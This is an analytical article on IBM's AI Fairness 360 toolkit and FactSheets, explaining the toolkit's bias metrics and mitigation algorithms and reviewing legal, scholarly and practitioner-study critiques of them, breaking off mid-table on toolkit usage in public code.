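# Critiques of AI Fairness 360 and AI FactSheets, the IBM tools co-authored by Aleksandra Mojsilović

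## What AI Fairness 360 does and what its authors claimed for it

AI Fairness 360 is an open-source software library of ready-made measures of bias in machine-learning models and procedures for reducing it. IBM Research released it in September 2018. Aleksandra Mojsilović, one of its creators, was then Head of AI Foundations at IBM Research, an IBM Fellow and co-director of IBM's Science for Social Good programme, according to her author page, The Next Web's *All Articles By Aleksandra Mojsilovic*. She now works at Google, where she is Senior Director at Google Research according to a third-party profile, The Org's *Aleksandra Mojsilovic*.

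*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the toolkit's design and the reasoning behind it. Mojsilović is one of its 18 listed authors, who worked at IBM laboratories in Yorktown Heights, New Delhi and Bangalore. The names are in alphabetical order, so they don't show who did what, and the paper's claims belong to all 18. In the same year, Mojsilović and other IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet in a separate paper, *FactSheets*. A FactSheet is a document in which the supplier of an AI service states the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance.

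The toolkit addresses bias that models learn from their training data. For example, a bank that trains a model on old loan files may teach it the prejudices of its past loan officers. In the launch announcement, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, the IBM Research team attributed unwanted bias to prejudice in the training data's labels and to over- or under-sampling of some groups. They wrote that all machine learning discriminates in a statistical sense, and that this becomes objectionable when it gives privileged groups a systematic advantage.

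### How the toolkit works

The user loads a table with one row per person, then makes three choices that the software cannot make. The user picks one column as the protected attribute, the characteristic (such as race or sex) that defines the groups being compared. The user also marks one value of that attribute as privileged, which Bellamy and colleagues use to mean a group with a historical, systematic advantage. Finally, the user marks one outcome as favourable, such as getting a loan, getting a job or not being arrested.

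These choices can be crude. In the census data that comes with the toolkit, race has two values, "White" and "Non-white". The COMPAS data consists of records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to study a tool for predicting reoffending. In this data, women are the privileged group and men the unprivileged one. Every number the toolkit produces afterwards depends on these choices.

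The next step is to compute fairness metrics, numbers that quantify unwanted bias in a dataset or in a model's predictions. The two simplest compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome:

$$\text{disparate impact ratio} = \frac{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{unprivileged})}{P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{privileged})}$$

$$\text{statistical parity difference} = P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{unprivileged}) - P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{privileged})$$

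Suppose a lender approves 30% of unprivileged applicants and 50% of privileged ones. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 and the difference is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.2. Perfect parity would give 1 and 0. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. The two metrics don't always change together, since approval rates of 75% and 95% give the same difference of −0.2 but a ratio of 0.79. Bellamy and colleagues call the ratio "disparate impact", which is also the name of a body of US discrimination law.

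Neither formula depends on whether the applicants would have repaid. Other metrics compare predictions with actual outcomes. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' true positive rates. If a model approved 60% of the unprivileged applicants who went on to repay and 80% of the privileged ones, the difference is −0.2. The average odds difference is the mean of that gap and the gap in false positive rates, which here are the shares of eventual defaulters whom the model approved. If it approved 10% of the unprivileged defaulters and 20% of the privileged ones, the second gap is −0.1 and the average odds difference is −0.15.

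The 2018 release had 71 metrics. When describing their tests, Bellamy and colleagues counted measures of classification accuracy and of the distance between original and altered records among these. Many of the rest overlap, since the software can report the same error rate as a difference or a ratio between groups. A few address individual fairness, the goal that similar individuals receive similar treatment, whereas the formulas above concern only group averages.

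If the numbers look bad, the user can apply a bias mitigation algorithm, a procedure that changes the training data, the learning process or the predictions to improve a fairness metric. The first release had nine of them, all from published research:

- Before training (four algorithms). Reweighing gives some records more weight than others. Optimized pre-processing edits features and labels, within limits on how far any one record may move. The disparate impact remover edits feature values but keeps the rank order within each group, and learning fair representations re-encodes the data so as to obscure the protected attribute.
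- During training (two algorithms). In adversarial debiasing, the classifier learns to predict accurately while a second model tries to guess the protected attribute from its predictions, and training penalises the classifier when the guesses succeed. The prejudice remover adds a penalty for discrimination to the learning objective.
- After training (three algorithms). Two of these change some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the groups' error rates closer together. Reject option classification looks at the cases about which the model is least certain, and gives the favourable outcome to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the privileged group.

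Reweighing is the easiest algorithm to follow by hand. In the lender example, the training data are past decisions on 100 applicants in each group. Overall, 80 of the 200 applicants, or 40%, got the loan. If group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 40 approvals, so the algorithm multiplies the weight of each of the 30 unprivileged approvals by 40/30 and that of each of the 50 privileged approvals by 40/50. It multiplies the weights of unprivileged refusals by 60/70 and those of privileged refusals by 60/50. The new weights leave the applicants' records unchanged but make the weighted approval rate 40% in both groups, so the ratio is 1 and the difference is 0.

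Reweighing therefore guarantees parity in the weighted training data, so finding it there shows little. In a worked example with census data, where the favourable outcome is an income above $50,000, Bellamy and colleagues report a statistical parity difference between women and men of −0.1974 in the training data, which reweighing brings close to zero. Applying the same weights to records held back for testing changes the difference from −0.2021 to −0.0119. This result is more encouraging, but it still describes weighted data. The user has to train a model and measure whether its predictions also improve, so the workflow ends with a second round of metrics.

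### The 2018 benchmark

Bellamy and colleagues compared the nine algorithms on three public datasets: the census data (45,222 records), a German credit dataset (1,000) and COMPAS (6,167). They split each dataset at random 25 times into training, validation and test sets, trained logistic regression, random forest and neural network classifiers, and scored the results on the four metrics defined above.

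Reweighing and optimized pre-processing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. The two randomised methods that work after training had little effect either way. Reject option classification improved fairness a lot but significantly reduced accuracy. The authors thought it a decent choice on average for users without access to the model's internals, "although it is brittle". The gains were more mixed on COMPAS.

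An algorithm that did well on one of the four metrics tended to do well on the others. This is weak evidence about whether the choice of metric matters in general, because all four are similar measures that compare rates between two groups.

The finding that has held up well is that the fairness metrics varied much more than accuracy across the 25 splits, especially on the small German dataset. Much of the difference arises because accuracy is calculated from the whole test set, while a fairness metric is the difference or ratio of two rates, each calculated from only part of it. The German test set has 300 people. For a group of 100, a 70% approval rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the other group's rate adds more error. A practitioner who runs the toolkit once on a small dataset could easily conclude that a model is fair because of a lucky split.

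The benchmark is modest evidence for the toolkit. It shows that the algorithms run and that several of them change the metrics they were designed to change. Public datasets cannot establish whether the people affected by a decision would be better off.

### What the authors promised, and the limits they set

Much of what critics later said against fairness metrics appears in some form in the paper itself. Bellamy and colleagues noted that the literature contained at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and that no model can satisfy all of them at once. They gave this as their reason for including so many metrics, writing that "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts" and that users must choose with the help of subject expertise and a "worldview".

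An introduction from O'Reilly uses SAT scores in university admissions to explain two views of fairness. Under "what you see is what you get", the scores reflect applicants' abilities, and an admissions office may compare them directly. Under "we're all equal", all groups have the same abilities, so a gap in average scores must come from something else. *AI Fairness 360*, a page of notes on Edwin Wenink's website, summarises how IBM's guidance material matches metrics to these views. Users who hold that all groups are equal should look at the disparate impact ratio or the statistical parity difference, while those who trust the observed data should look at the average odds difference. The software can compute all of these metrics, but it cannot determine which view is right about a given set of exam scores, and whether a model passes may depend on which view is used.

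The same notes quote IBM's most restrictive statement about its own product. IBM confined the toolkit to "a very limited setting", allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, where some statistical notion of sameness is wanted. Even there, IBM described the code as "only a starting point to a broader discussion among multiple stakeholders". Bellamy and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their conclusion, writing that their metrics and algorithms belong to distributive justice, the question of who in a society receives which benefits, and "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". They left other aspects of fairness, such as compensating people for harm already done, to future work.

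All this is hard to reconcile with other things IBM and the authors wrote. One design goal in the paper is that users should "go from raw data to a fair model as easily as possible". The same sentence requires that they comprehend the intermediate results, which helps, but the stated goal is still "a fair model", and the authors acknowledge that a model can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. In the launch announcement, IBM Research went further and invited people to use the toolkit to "help engender trust in AI and make the world more equitable for all", though it conceded a few paragraphs later that choosing among the metrics and algorithms "may be confusing". The project's front page on GitHub, where most developers will encounter the toolkit, repeats that concession and links to the guidance. But it omits the restriction to a very limited setting, and names finance, human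 resources, healthcare and education as intended fields of use.

The claims about novelty and usability should also be discounted a little. Bellamy and colleagues called the toolkit the first to combine metrics, mitigation algorithms, explanations of the metrics and industrial usability. They acknowledged that several earlier libraries had offered metrics and that a few had also offered mitigation. The explanations in the first release were "basic reporting", either a line of text containing the metric's value or a structured file that added its definition and ideal value. As evidence that the toolkit was easy to use, they cited an outside researcher who contributed an algorithm within days and found the code easy to follow, but they admitted that they could not generalise from one user. They also simplified the web demonstration after its first design overwhelmed people.

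Mojsilović's own statements are more cautious than the launch announcement but share its confidence in measurement. *We need to build AI systems we can trust* (The Next Web, 2018), a first-person article that appears to be hers, argues for defining the dimensions of trusted AI "as scientific objectives" and then building tools to meet them. It says that much remains to be done on bias, but that developers "can begin to incorporate bias checking and mitigation principles". It ends by asking engineers to work with users, stakeholders and experts from other disciplines. In a blog post on the FactSheets proposal, which VentureBeat quoted at length, she wrote that progress on fairness and safety "will not be enough" without the ability to measure and communicate how a system performs on them. In 2020, she and Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, signed IBM's *Accelerating the Path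 Towards AI Transparency*, which says the purpose of FactSheets is "to promote human decision-making".

In these passages, Mojsilović assumes that an engineering team can specify and score fairness, but she does not promise that software can make a model fair. A critic who wants to argue with her, rather than with IBM's publicity, should probably start with that assumption.

### From IBM to the Linux Foundation

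IBM transferred the toolkit to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI, in 2020. LF AI (2020) announced on 22 September that it had accepted AI Fairness 360 and two sister projects, on adversarial robustness and explainability, under "vendor-neutral and open governance". The project's page at LF AI dates the transfer to July. By then the toolkit also had an interface for the R programming language. It kept growing for some years, and its GitHub page now lists 15 mitigation algorithms.

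Development has since nearly stopped. piwheels' *aif360*, a record of the package's releases, dates the latest version, 0.6.1, to 8 April 2024, and PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, still listed it as the newest in October 2026. The last code change that Ecosyste.ms had recorded by May 2025 was from December 2024. The developers support Python only up to version 3.11, which came out in 2022. A snapshot from around 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, counts two commits (saved changes to the code) in the preceding year and 210 open issues. The project relied heavily on Samuel Hoffman, one of the paper's 18 authors, who made 160 of the 358 commits listed in the snapshot.

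People still install AI Fairness 360, though. The same snapshot shows about 21,600 downloads a month, a figure that includes automated installations and so overstates the number of practitioners. The foundation has not retired the project either. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* directory listed it without the "Archived" label that some other projects carry. AI Fairness 360 has lasted well by the standards of its field. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) found that 53% of the 50 fairness projects it examined on GitHub became inactive within three years, whereas new versions of IBM's toolkit were still coming out more than five years after its launch.

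## Arguments that fairness metrics oversimplify law and justice

The disparate impact ratio in AI Fairness 360 shares its name with US disparate impact law. That law covers practices that are neutral in form but disadvantage a protected group, such as a height requirement that excludes more women than men. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the shared name leads computer scientists to mistake a small calculation for a legal test. Their paper is a technical report from Parity Technologies, where two of the three worked.

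### From a rule of thumb to a metric

Watkins and colleagues separate three things that people call "disparate impact": the body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that a particular organisation broke that law, and the metric. Michael Feldman and four other computer scientists introduced the metric in 2015, and they defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or less.

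The 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, part of the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the guidelines, agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a term Watkins and colleagues treat as synonymous with disparate impact. A smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting produced an unusual pool of applicants.

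Watkins and colleagues trace how this guidance turned into the 2015 definition. The definition treats what had been evidence of disparate impact as disparate impact itself. It extends the guidance from employment decisions to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, and from race, sex and ethnic group to any attribute with two values. It also uses the majority group in place of the group with the highest rate.

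Combining racial groups can change the result a great deal. Suppose an employer hires 50% of white applicants, 60% of applicants from one minority and 36% from another minority with the same number of applicants. The four-fifths rule compares the lowest rate, 36%, with the highest, 60%, for a ratio of 0.6. A user who codes race as "White" and "Non-white", as in the toolkit's census data, compares 48% with 50% and gets 0.96.

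### What a court weighs

A judge could decide very little from the ratio alone. Watkins and colleagues write that, under the law as of 2022, a plaintiff first had to choose a population for comparison. A plaintiff who complained that too few women work as firefighters in Brooklyn might use the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some plaintiffs lost because they chose too broad a population, though courts sometimes accepted figures for the general public. In AI Fairness 360, the comparison population is by default the people in the user's table. A table of applicants omits women who never applied because of the employer's reputation, so the ratio could still be a perfect 1.

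The plaintiff also needs a suitable statistical test. Courts commonly accept the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, which both estimate how easily chance could produce the gap, but the two can give different results. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's test, while another found one using the chi-squared test. The plaintiff must then show that the defendant's practice caused the gap.

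If the plaintiff proves all this, the defendant can still argue business necessity, for example that a hiring requirement serves the employer's goals for the job. Lending regulators may ask a bank for evidence that its model is the least discriminatory of those that are profitable enough. A bank that finds a less discriminatory alternative has to use it, and should then assess that model from the beginning. So a practice with a ratio of 0.6 may be lawful and one with a ratio of 0.9 unlawful.

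Watkins and colleagues conclude that the metric is "irrelevant" to a legal finding. This is right about what settles a court case but too strong as advice to a company, because the paper leaves out regulators' use of the four-fifths rule for brevity. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, reports that the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule in a June 2023 speech as "a check" that officials use at the start of an investigation. She also found it worrisome when employers or vendors suggest that reaching 80% is enough. Companies therefore have a good reason to calculate the ratio, since a low one could draw the regulator's attention.

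### Three ways to misread the ratio

The ratio can also mislead outside court. Suppose an agency approves 97% of benefit claims from one group and 99% from another. The ratio is 0.97 / 0.99 = 0.98, which looks almost perfect. But the agency rejects 3% of the first group's claims and 1% of the second's, so it rejects the first group's claims three times as often. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ most when the bad outcome is rare, as with accusations of fraud.

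Watkins and colleagues point out that swapping the favourable and unfavourable outcomes gives a different metric, but later in the paper they mistakenly write that the swap gives the reciprocal. The swap can change a value of 0.98 to 3, for example, whereas the reciprocal of 0.98 is 1.02.

Small numbers cause a different error. If an employer hires 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Yet the employer could not have split seven jobs more evenly between the two groups. One more hire from the first group would bring the ratio to 1.

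With large numbers, the threshold can fail in the other direction. Suppose a lender approves 8,500 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 9,500 of 10,000 from another, so it rejects 1,500 people from the first group and 500 from the second. The ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which passes. But the gap of 10 percentage points is about 24 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

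The 1978 guidelines include exceptions for cases like the last two, which a bare cut-off of 0.8 lacks. A user can avoid all three errors by checking the counts, the rejection rates and a margin of error alongside the ratio, so the examples are an argument against relying on the ratio alone, not against calculating it.

### What Watkins and colleagues found in AI Fairness 360

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits, counting more than 175,000 downloads of AI Fairness 360. They recorded that it calls the metric the "disparate impact ratio" and suggests an 80% threshold, and they cited two places. IBM's graphical tutorial displays the threshold. A worked example on medical spending gives the condition

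$$1 - \min\left(r, \frac{1}{r}\right) < 0.2$$

where $r$ is the ratio, and describes this as "typically desired for classifier predictions to be fair". The condition holds when the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. Medical spending has nothing to do with hiring, so here IBM's developers did carry an employment rule into a field for which US regulators never wrote it.

Watkins and colleagues criticize IBM less severely than some other developers. They quote no statement by IBM that a model within the range complies with the law. The developers of Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring company pymetrics, called the 80% ratio a "legal requirement". The developers of Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, applied the same limits to other metrics, such as false positive rates, and awarded a "pass". Watkins and colleagues praise only Microsoft's Fairlearn, which avoids both the legal name and the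 threshold. But they found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and took the 80% from AI Fairness 360.

Like that data scientist, IBM's early users wanted a cut-off. Bellamy and colleagues report learning from feedback on their web demonstration that it was important to show a colour-coded range of values "considered fair or biased". The colours make a chart easier to read, but they also present a measurement as a judgement about fairness.

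Mojsilović and her co-authors had themselves rejected fixed thresholds. *FactSheets* has 13 authors, seven of whom also worked on the toolkit. They wrote that "there are no immutable thresholds on fairness metrics" that apply in isolation from context, and gave the 80% rule as their example. They added that interpreting the numbers is subjective even in lending, where the calculations are explicit. Critics therefore can't fairly accuse them of believing that 0.8 marks the boundary of fairness. But they made the remark in a paper about documentation. A practitioner working through the medical example would see only the condition above, so the warning should have appeared there, next to the number.

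Watkins and colleagues are less convincing about the toolkit's disparate impact remover. They say it reflects the misconception that removing bias just means transforming the data until the ratio passes. But the algorithm doesn't change the recorded outcomes, so, as Bellamy and colleagues note, the ratio in the data stays the same. Any improvement can appear only in the predictions of a model trained on the edited data.

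### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon studied how such methods spread through official guidance. They examined more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. These ranged from questionnaires and procurement rules to software. They flagged seven of the 18 (39%) because the tools' publishers mentioned, recommended or incorporated the four-fifths rule, SHAP or LIME. SHAP and LIME are popular techniques for estimating which inputs contributed most to a model's output, and researchers have found that both can mislead.

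The review names AI Fairness 360 as one of three fairness products that carry the four-fifths rule into other tools. Four of the seven flagged tools refer to it: two from Singapore, one from the US Government Accountability Office, and a catalogue kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The other three were flagged only because of SHAP or LIME.

The 39% includes any tool that mentioned a faulty fix, but press coverage treated it as the share of tools that were broken. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* is typical, and Kaye also used the phrase "faulty AI fixes" in interviews. The Government Accountability Office is on the list solely because it gave AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. Chile's procurement rules are on it because they say a supplier could use LIME, yet when Hendrix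 (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, asked Kaye for a model worth highlighting, she chose Chile's.

This review's evidence against IBM's toolkit is also thin. Kaye and Dixon flagged the toolkit because its documentation for the disparate impact remover cites the 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, which contains the 80% definition. That citation does not show that the algorithm applies the threshold. The medical example that Watkins and colleagues found is better evidence.

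Kaye and Dixon flagged 15 entries in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, three for the four-fifths rule (including AI Fairness 360) and 12 for SHAP, LIME or related methods. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, gave the organisation's response to Andrews in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. She agreed with the concerns, but said the OECD could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. She added that it was working on a way for people to report problems.

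Two years later, in December 2025, the OECD catalogue's page on the toolkit, *IBM AI Fairness 360*, still had no warning about the four-fifths rule. It had a general disclaimer and named the same broad fields of use as the project's GitHub page. The OECD states in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* that it does not independently verify what contributors submit, so a listing there is not a sign of quality.

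### Abstraction, automation and substantive fairness

The legal critique concerns one metric and one country. Other scholars have made broader arguments that would still apply if IBM renamed the ratio and removed the threshold.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler and two colleagues, argues that a technical fix designed in isolation may fail in use. Computer scientists isolate a problem from its surroundings so that they can define its inputs and outputs, and they value solutions that others can reuse. But whether a decision is fair depends on those surroundings, including the people who act on a model's output and the institution they work for. Kaye and Dixon quote the paper's warning that such abstractions can make interventions "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided". Selbst and his colleagues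 call one version of the problem the portability trap, which is moving a solution from one social setting to another without asking whether it still fits. Kaye and Dixon give the example of an algorithm for predicting reoffending that someone reuses to predict loan defaults.

Two of these critics, Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had also helped write the 2015 paper that introduced the metric. Their argument fits AI Fairness 360 well in one respect, because the same few lines of code produce the same ratio for loans, arrests and medical care. A bank might use the ratio to show that its model treats two groups alike, even though branch managers overrule the model more often for one of them. Running the same metric on the managers' final decisions would catch the problem, but only if someone at the bank thinks to look beyond the model.

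In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) argue that software cannot take over the judgment of whether a practice is discriminatory under European law. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large, and they have set no consistent threshold. Software needs someone to fix those choices in advance. Wachter and her co-authors still propose a standard statistic as a starting point for judges, regulators and companies. They object to automated verdicts, so their criticism would largely not apply to a toolkit that only reported numbers.

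Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) is the hardest of the three to answer. Green calls the usual approach "formal" fairness because it examines a single decision procedure in isolation. When groups live in unequal conditions, the formal criteria conflict, so every procedure violates at least one of them. AI Fairness 360's metrics can show this conflict. If 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group and 80 of 100 in another would repay, a model that predicts perfectly approves exactly those people. Its equal opportunity difference is 0, the ideal value, but its disparate impact ratio is 60 / 80 = 0.75. Approving 70 in each group would raise the ratio to 1, but the lender would have to lend to 10 people in the first group who will default and refuse 10 in the second who would have repaid. The equal opportunity difference would then be 0.125.

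Neither number helps explain why fewer people in the first group can repay, or helps decide whether a refused loan should do so much damage. Green concludes that reformers should start with those questions and ask whether an algorithm would reduce the underlying inequality, an approach he calls "substantive" fairness. Sometimes the better reform will be to soften the consequences of a bad score, or to do without the algorithm.

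### Which arguments defeat the toolkit itself

The 80% threshold in IBM's teaching material and the ratio's legal name were both defects in the product, because a user who followed the instructions exactly could still misunderstand the law. Both would be easy to fix, as Fairlearn shows. The rest of the legal argument, about populations, tests and business necessity, applies only to someone who presents the ratio as proof of compliance. The portability argument and Wachter's argument also apply mainly to misuse, though a colour-coded chart makes that misuse more likely.

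Green's argument goes further, because even a user who chose the right metric and read it correctly would have examined only one procedure. Bellamy and colleagues had conceded this in their conclusion, but the argument still defeats their stated goal of "a fair model". It does not show that users should stop measuring. In the lender example above, each of the 1,500 refusals might look reasonable in its own file, and the bank's managers would probably not uncover the pattern by discussing justice, so someone has to count the refusals. Disparate impact law starts from a comparison of groups for much the same reason, and Watkins and colleagues accept that computer scientists can help with the statistical evidence.

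None of these authors establishes how much harm the metrics have done. Watkins and colleagues infer a large risk of improper legal claims from at least 600,000 downloads of the toolkits they surveyed, but they don't document any such claims. A misleading ratio could cause harm by reassuring a company that discriminates, or by leading a company to alter a sound model because of a chance result. Measuring how often either happens would require records of what companies did after they saw the ratio and what then happened to applicants. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that nobody knows how many users understand where the 80% comes from. Kaye also told Andrews that the reviewers didn't know enough about one of the flagged tools, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, to say how much its reference to the four-fifths rule affects how it works.

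## What studies of practitioners found

Several research groups have studied how practitioners, the people who build or manage machine-learning systems at work, handle fairness toolkits, though nobody has counted how many users of AI Fairness 360 understand its numbers. Some researchers watched people work on a set task, which can expose mistakes that the people themselves don't notice. Others used interviews and surveys, which cover conditions at work but depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. Most recently, researchers have searched public code, which shows what developers kept but rarely why they kept it.

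Bellamy and colleagues, IBM's own team, tried early clickable mock-ups of the toolkit's web demonstration in which users chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming, because "it required choices they were not yet equipped to make". In the redesigned version, users start by choosing just a dataset, from three options. The page then shows the results for two protected attributes on five metrics, with coloured ranges for "fair" and "biased". Users then pick a bias mitigation algorithm and compare the numbers before and after.

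The paper doesn't report how many people tried the mock-ups, so this is an anecdote about a design process. It is still awkward for IBM, because the redesign made the demonstration easier by removing decisions that a practitioner with real data must still make in the Python library.

### First-time users on a set task

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Wesley Deng and six colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners who were new to fairness toolkits to think aloud as they tried AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn on data about students. They also ran an anonymous survey to see how widely their observations applied. Up to 56 people answered each question.

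Nine of the 11 participants treated sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to fix bias by removing or ignoring such attributes. This usually fails because other columns carry the same information. Suppose a school has equal numbers of girls and boys, and 80% of the girls and 20% of the boys take an optional course. A model with no column for sex can still give lower scores to everyone who took the course, and four-fifths of those students are girls. A user who deletes the column also can't use the toolkit to detect this bias, because the toolkit needs the column to compare the groups.

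Five of seven participants turned a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number, into a classification problem to suit the tools. The design of AI Fairness 360 encourages this because the dataset type that Bellamy and colleagues describe for its main group metrics allows only two outcomes, favourable and unfavourable. But the conversion can hide the gap the user is looking for. If a model predicts a mark of 11 out of 20 for every girl and 16 for every boy, and the user counts 10 or more as a pass, both groups pass at the same rate and the disparate impact ratio is 1, its ideal value.

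Most participants copied example code, which is a normal way to learn a new library, but the examples contain choices made for a different problem. A user who copied IBM's medical-spending example would also copy its 80% threshold.

Participants also saw value in the toolkits, including as a way to learn about fairness. They made their mistakes while using the software for the first time, on unfamiliar data, so regular users might do better. The study also doesn't show how the same people would have worked without a toolkit. Someone who deletes the column for sex while using AI Fairness 360 might well have deleted it anyway, so the toolkits failed to prevent that mistake but didn't necessarily cause it. The switch to classification is easier to attribute to the tools, since participants made it in order to use them.

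### Before and after a tutorial

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closer to measuring a toolkit's effect. They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360 and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. Each participant planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial, five on each toolkit, and did a similar task about predicting the use of medical services.

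Before the tutorial, the newcomers didn't think about fairness on their own. Afterwards, they discussed whether the model's predictions might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered ways to reduce bias. This is the best evidence that toolkits do some good, but the toolkit may not explain the whole change. The interviewers also asked about harm throughout the session, and there was no comparison group of newcomers who did the second task without a toolkit. When asked whether seeing the toolkit had changed their view of harms, one participant credited the discussion more.

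The interviewers found no sign that toolkits improved or worsened how people thought about harms beyond unfair predictions, such as harm from a hospital using a predictive model when it shouldn't use one at all.

Twelve of the 30 practitioners took the toolkits at face value, either applying every available metric without considering what it meant or declaring a model satisfactory once some metric, often an arbitrary one, reached a certain value. They included six of the ten people who were inexperienced with fairness, four of the nine with more experience and two of the 11 with the most. It makes sense that less experienced people would do this more often, but the groups are small, and chance could plausibly explain the difference between the least and most experienced (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08).

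How people learned about fairness may matter more than how long they had worked on it. Half of those who learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all the metrics without reflecting on what they meant. All ten who had spent more time with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged the choices by the use case. Those conversations may have taught them to be critical, or they may have sought out such conversations because they were already critical. IBM had described the code in its guidance as a starting point for a discussion among stakeholders, but most of the 30 practitioners didn't mention making much effort to involve other people.

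Participants disagreed about how toolkits affect practitioners' thinking. Among those with more experience of fairness, 55% voiced concerns, including that toolkits narrow people's view of the problem. One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Another thought the toolkits' main benefit was that their many options make practitioners realise how difficult fairness is.

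Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between how users of AI Fairness 360 and users of Fairlearn, its main competitor, thought about harm. This is a little surprising, since Fairlearn avoids the 80% threshold and includes warnings about the limits of its methods. But the newcomers didn't see those warnings during the session, and a comparison between such small groups could easily miss a moderate effect. The result gives no reason to think that AI Fairness 360 is worse than Fairlearn, but it doesn't rule out that better warnings would help.

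### Evidence on the design of toolkits

Practitioners seem to act on what a toolkit shows them. In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues put 20 practitioners in a simulated scenario where they used fairness toolkits to make critical decisions. The surveys and interviews indicated that the toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, but that the presentation of the results needed much improvement. Poor presentation is a problem when the results have this much influence, and it makes details such as the coloured ranges in IBM's demonstration more important than they might look.

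In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, who both later worked on Deng's study, compared six open-source toolkits with practitioners' needs, using a focus group, an interview and an anonymous survey. Thirunahari's slides about their paper, also titled *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list the problems Lee and Singh found: poor compatibility and integration with other tools, inadequate documentation and support, and a need for more complex algorithms. These complaints concern toolkits in general and are mostly about convenience, but busy teams will probably skip a toolkit that is inconvenient to use.

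In *Fairkit-learn*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues describe a study of 54 students that compared their own toolkit, a rival to AI Fairness 360, with AI Fairness 360 and scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library with no fairness features. Fairkit-learn can evaluate thousands of models and display only the few with the best trade-offs, leaving out any model that another beats on fairness or accuracy without being worse on the other. They found that students using fairkit-learn produced models with a better balance of fairness and quality than students using either of the other tools.

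The study's most striking numbers, models "up to 67% more fair and 10% more accurate", are best cases. They come from a comparison with scikit-learn, not IBM's toolkit. "More fair" means a better score on a fairness metric, so the results don't address doubts about the metrics themselves. The developers also had an interest in the outcome.

Still, the result is plausible, and it is less damaging to IBM than it sounds. Fairkit-learn builds on AI Fairness 360 and supports all of its metrics, along with its algorithms for use before and after training. It adds a way to explore many models and see the trade-offs between several metrics at once, which Johnson and colleagues say AI Fairness 360 lacks. So the study suggests that people choose better when the software shows the alternatives side by side, even if the metrics are the same.

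### What developers keep in public code

AI Fairness 360 attracts a lot of interest on GitHub. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, which Johnson also co-authored, counted 838 forks of it, twice Fairlearn's 418. A fork is a copy that another developer makes, often to build on the original, but it doesn't show that anyone used the software on a real decision.

For *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues looked for actual use of fairness toolkits by searching GitHub in March 2025 for Python code that imports any of seven toolkits. They found 1,096 repositories. Almost half were academic and teaching material (258) or code for reproducing research papers (275). Only 31, or 2.8%, appeared to be projects to build or apply a particular model. After the researchers removed copies and projects where a toolkit appeared only in documentation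 or illustrative snippets, 20 remained.

In the latest versions of those 20 projects, they counted 106 calls to fairness toolkits, meaning places where the code invokes a toolkit's function. They classified 99 of these as measuring or displaying bias and seven as trying to reduce it:

| Toolkit | Calls that measure bias | Calls that mitigate bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | 34 | 6 |
| Fairlearn | 50 | 1 |
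| Aequitas | 11 | 0 |
| Themis-ML | 4 | 0 |

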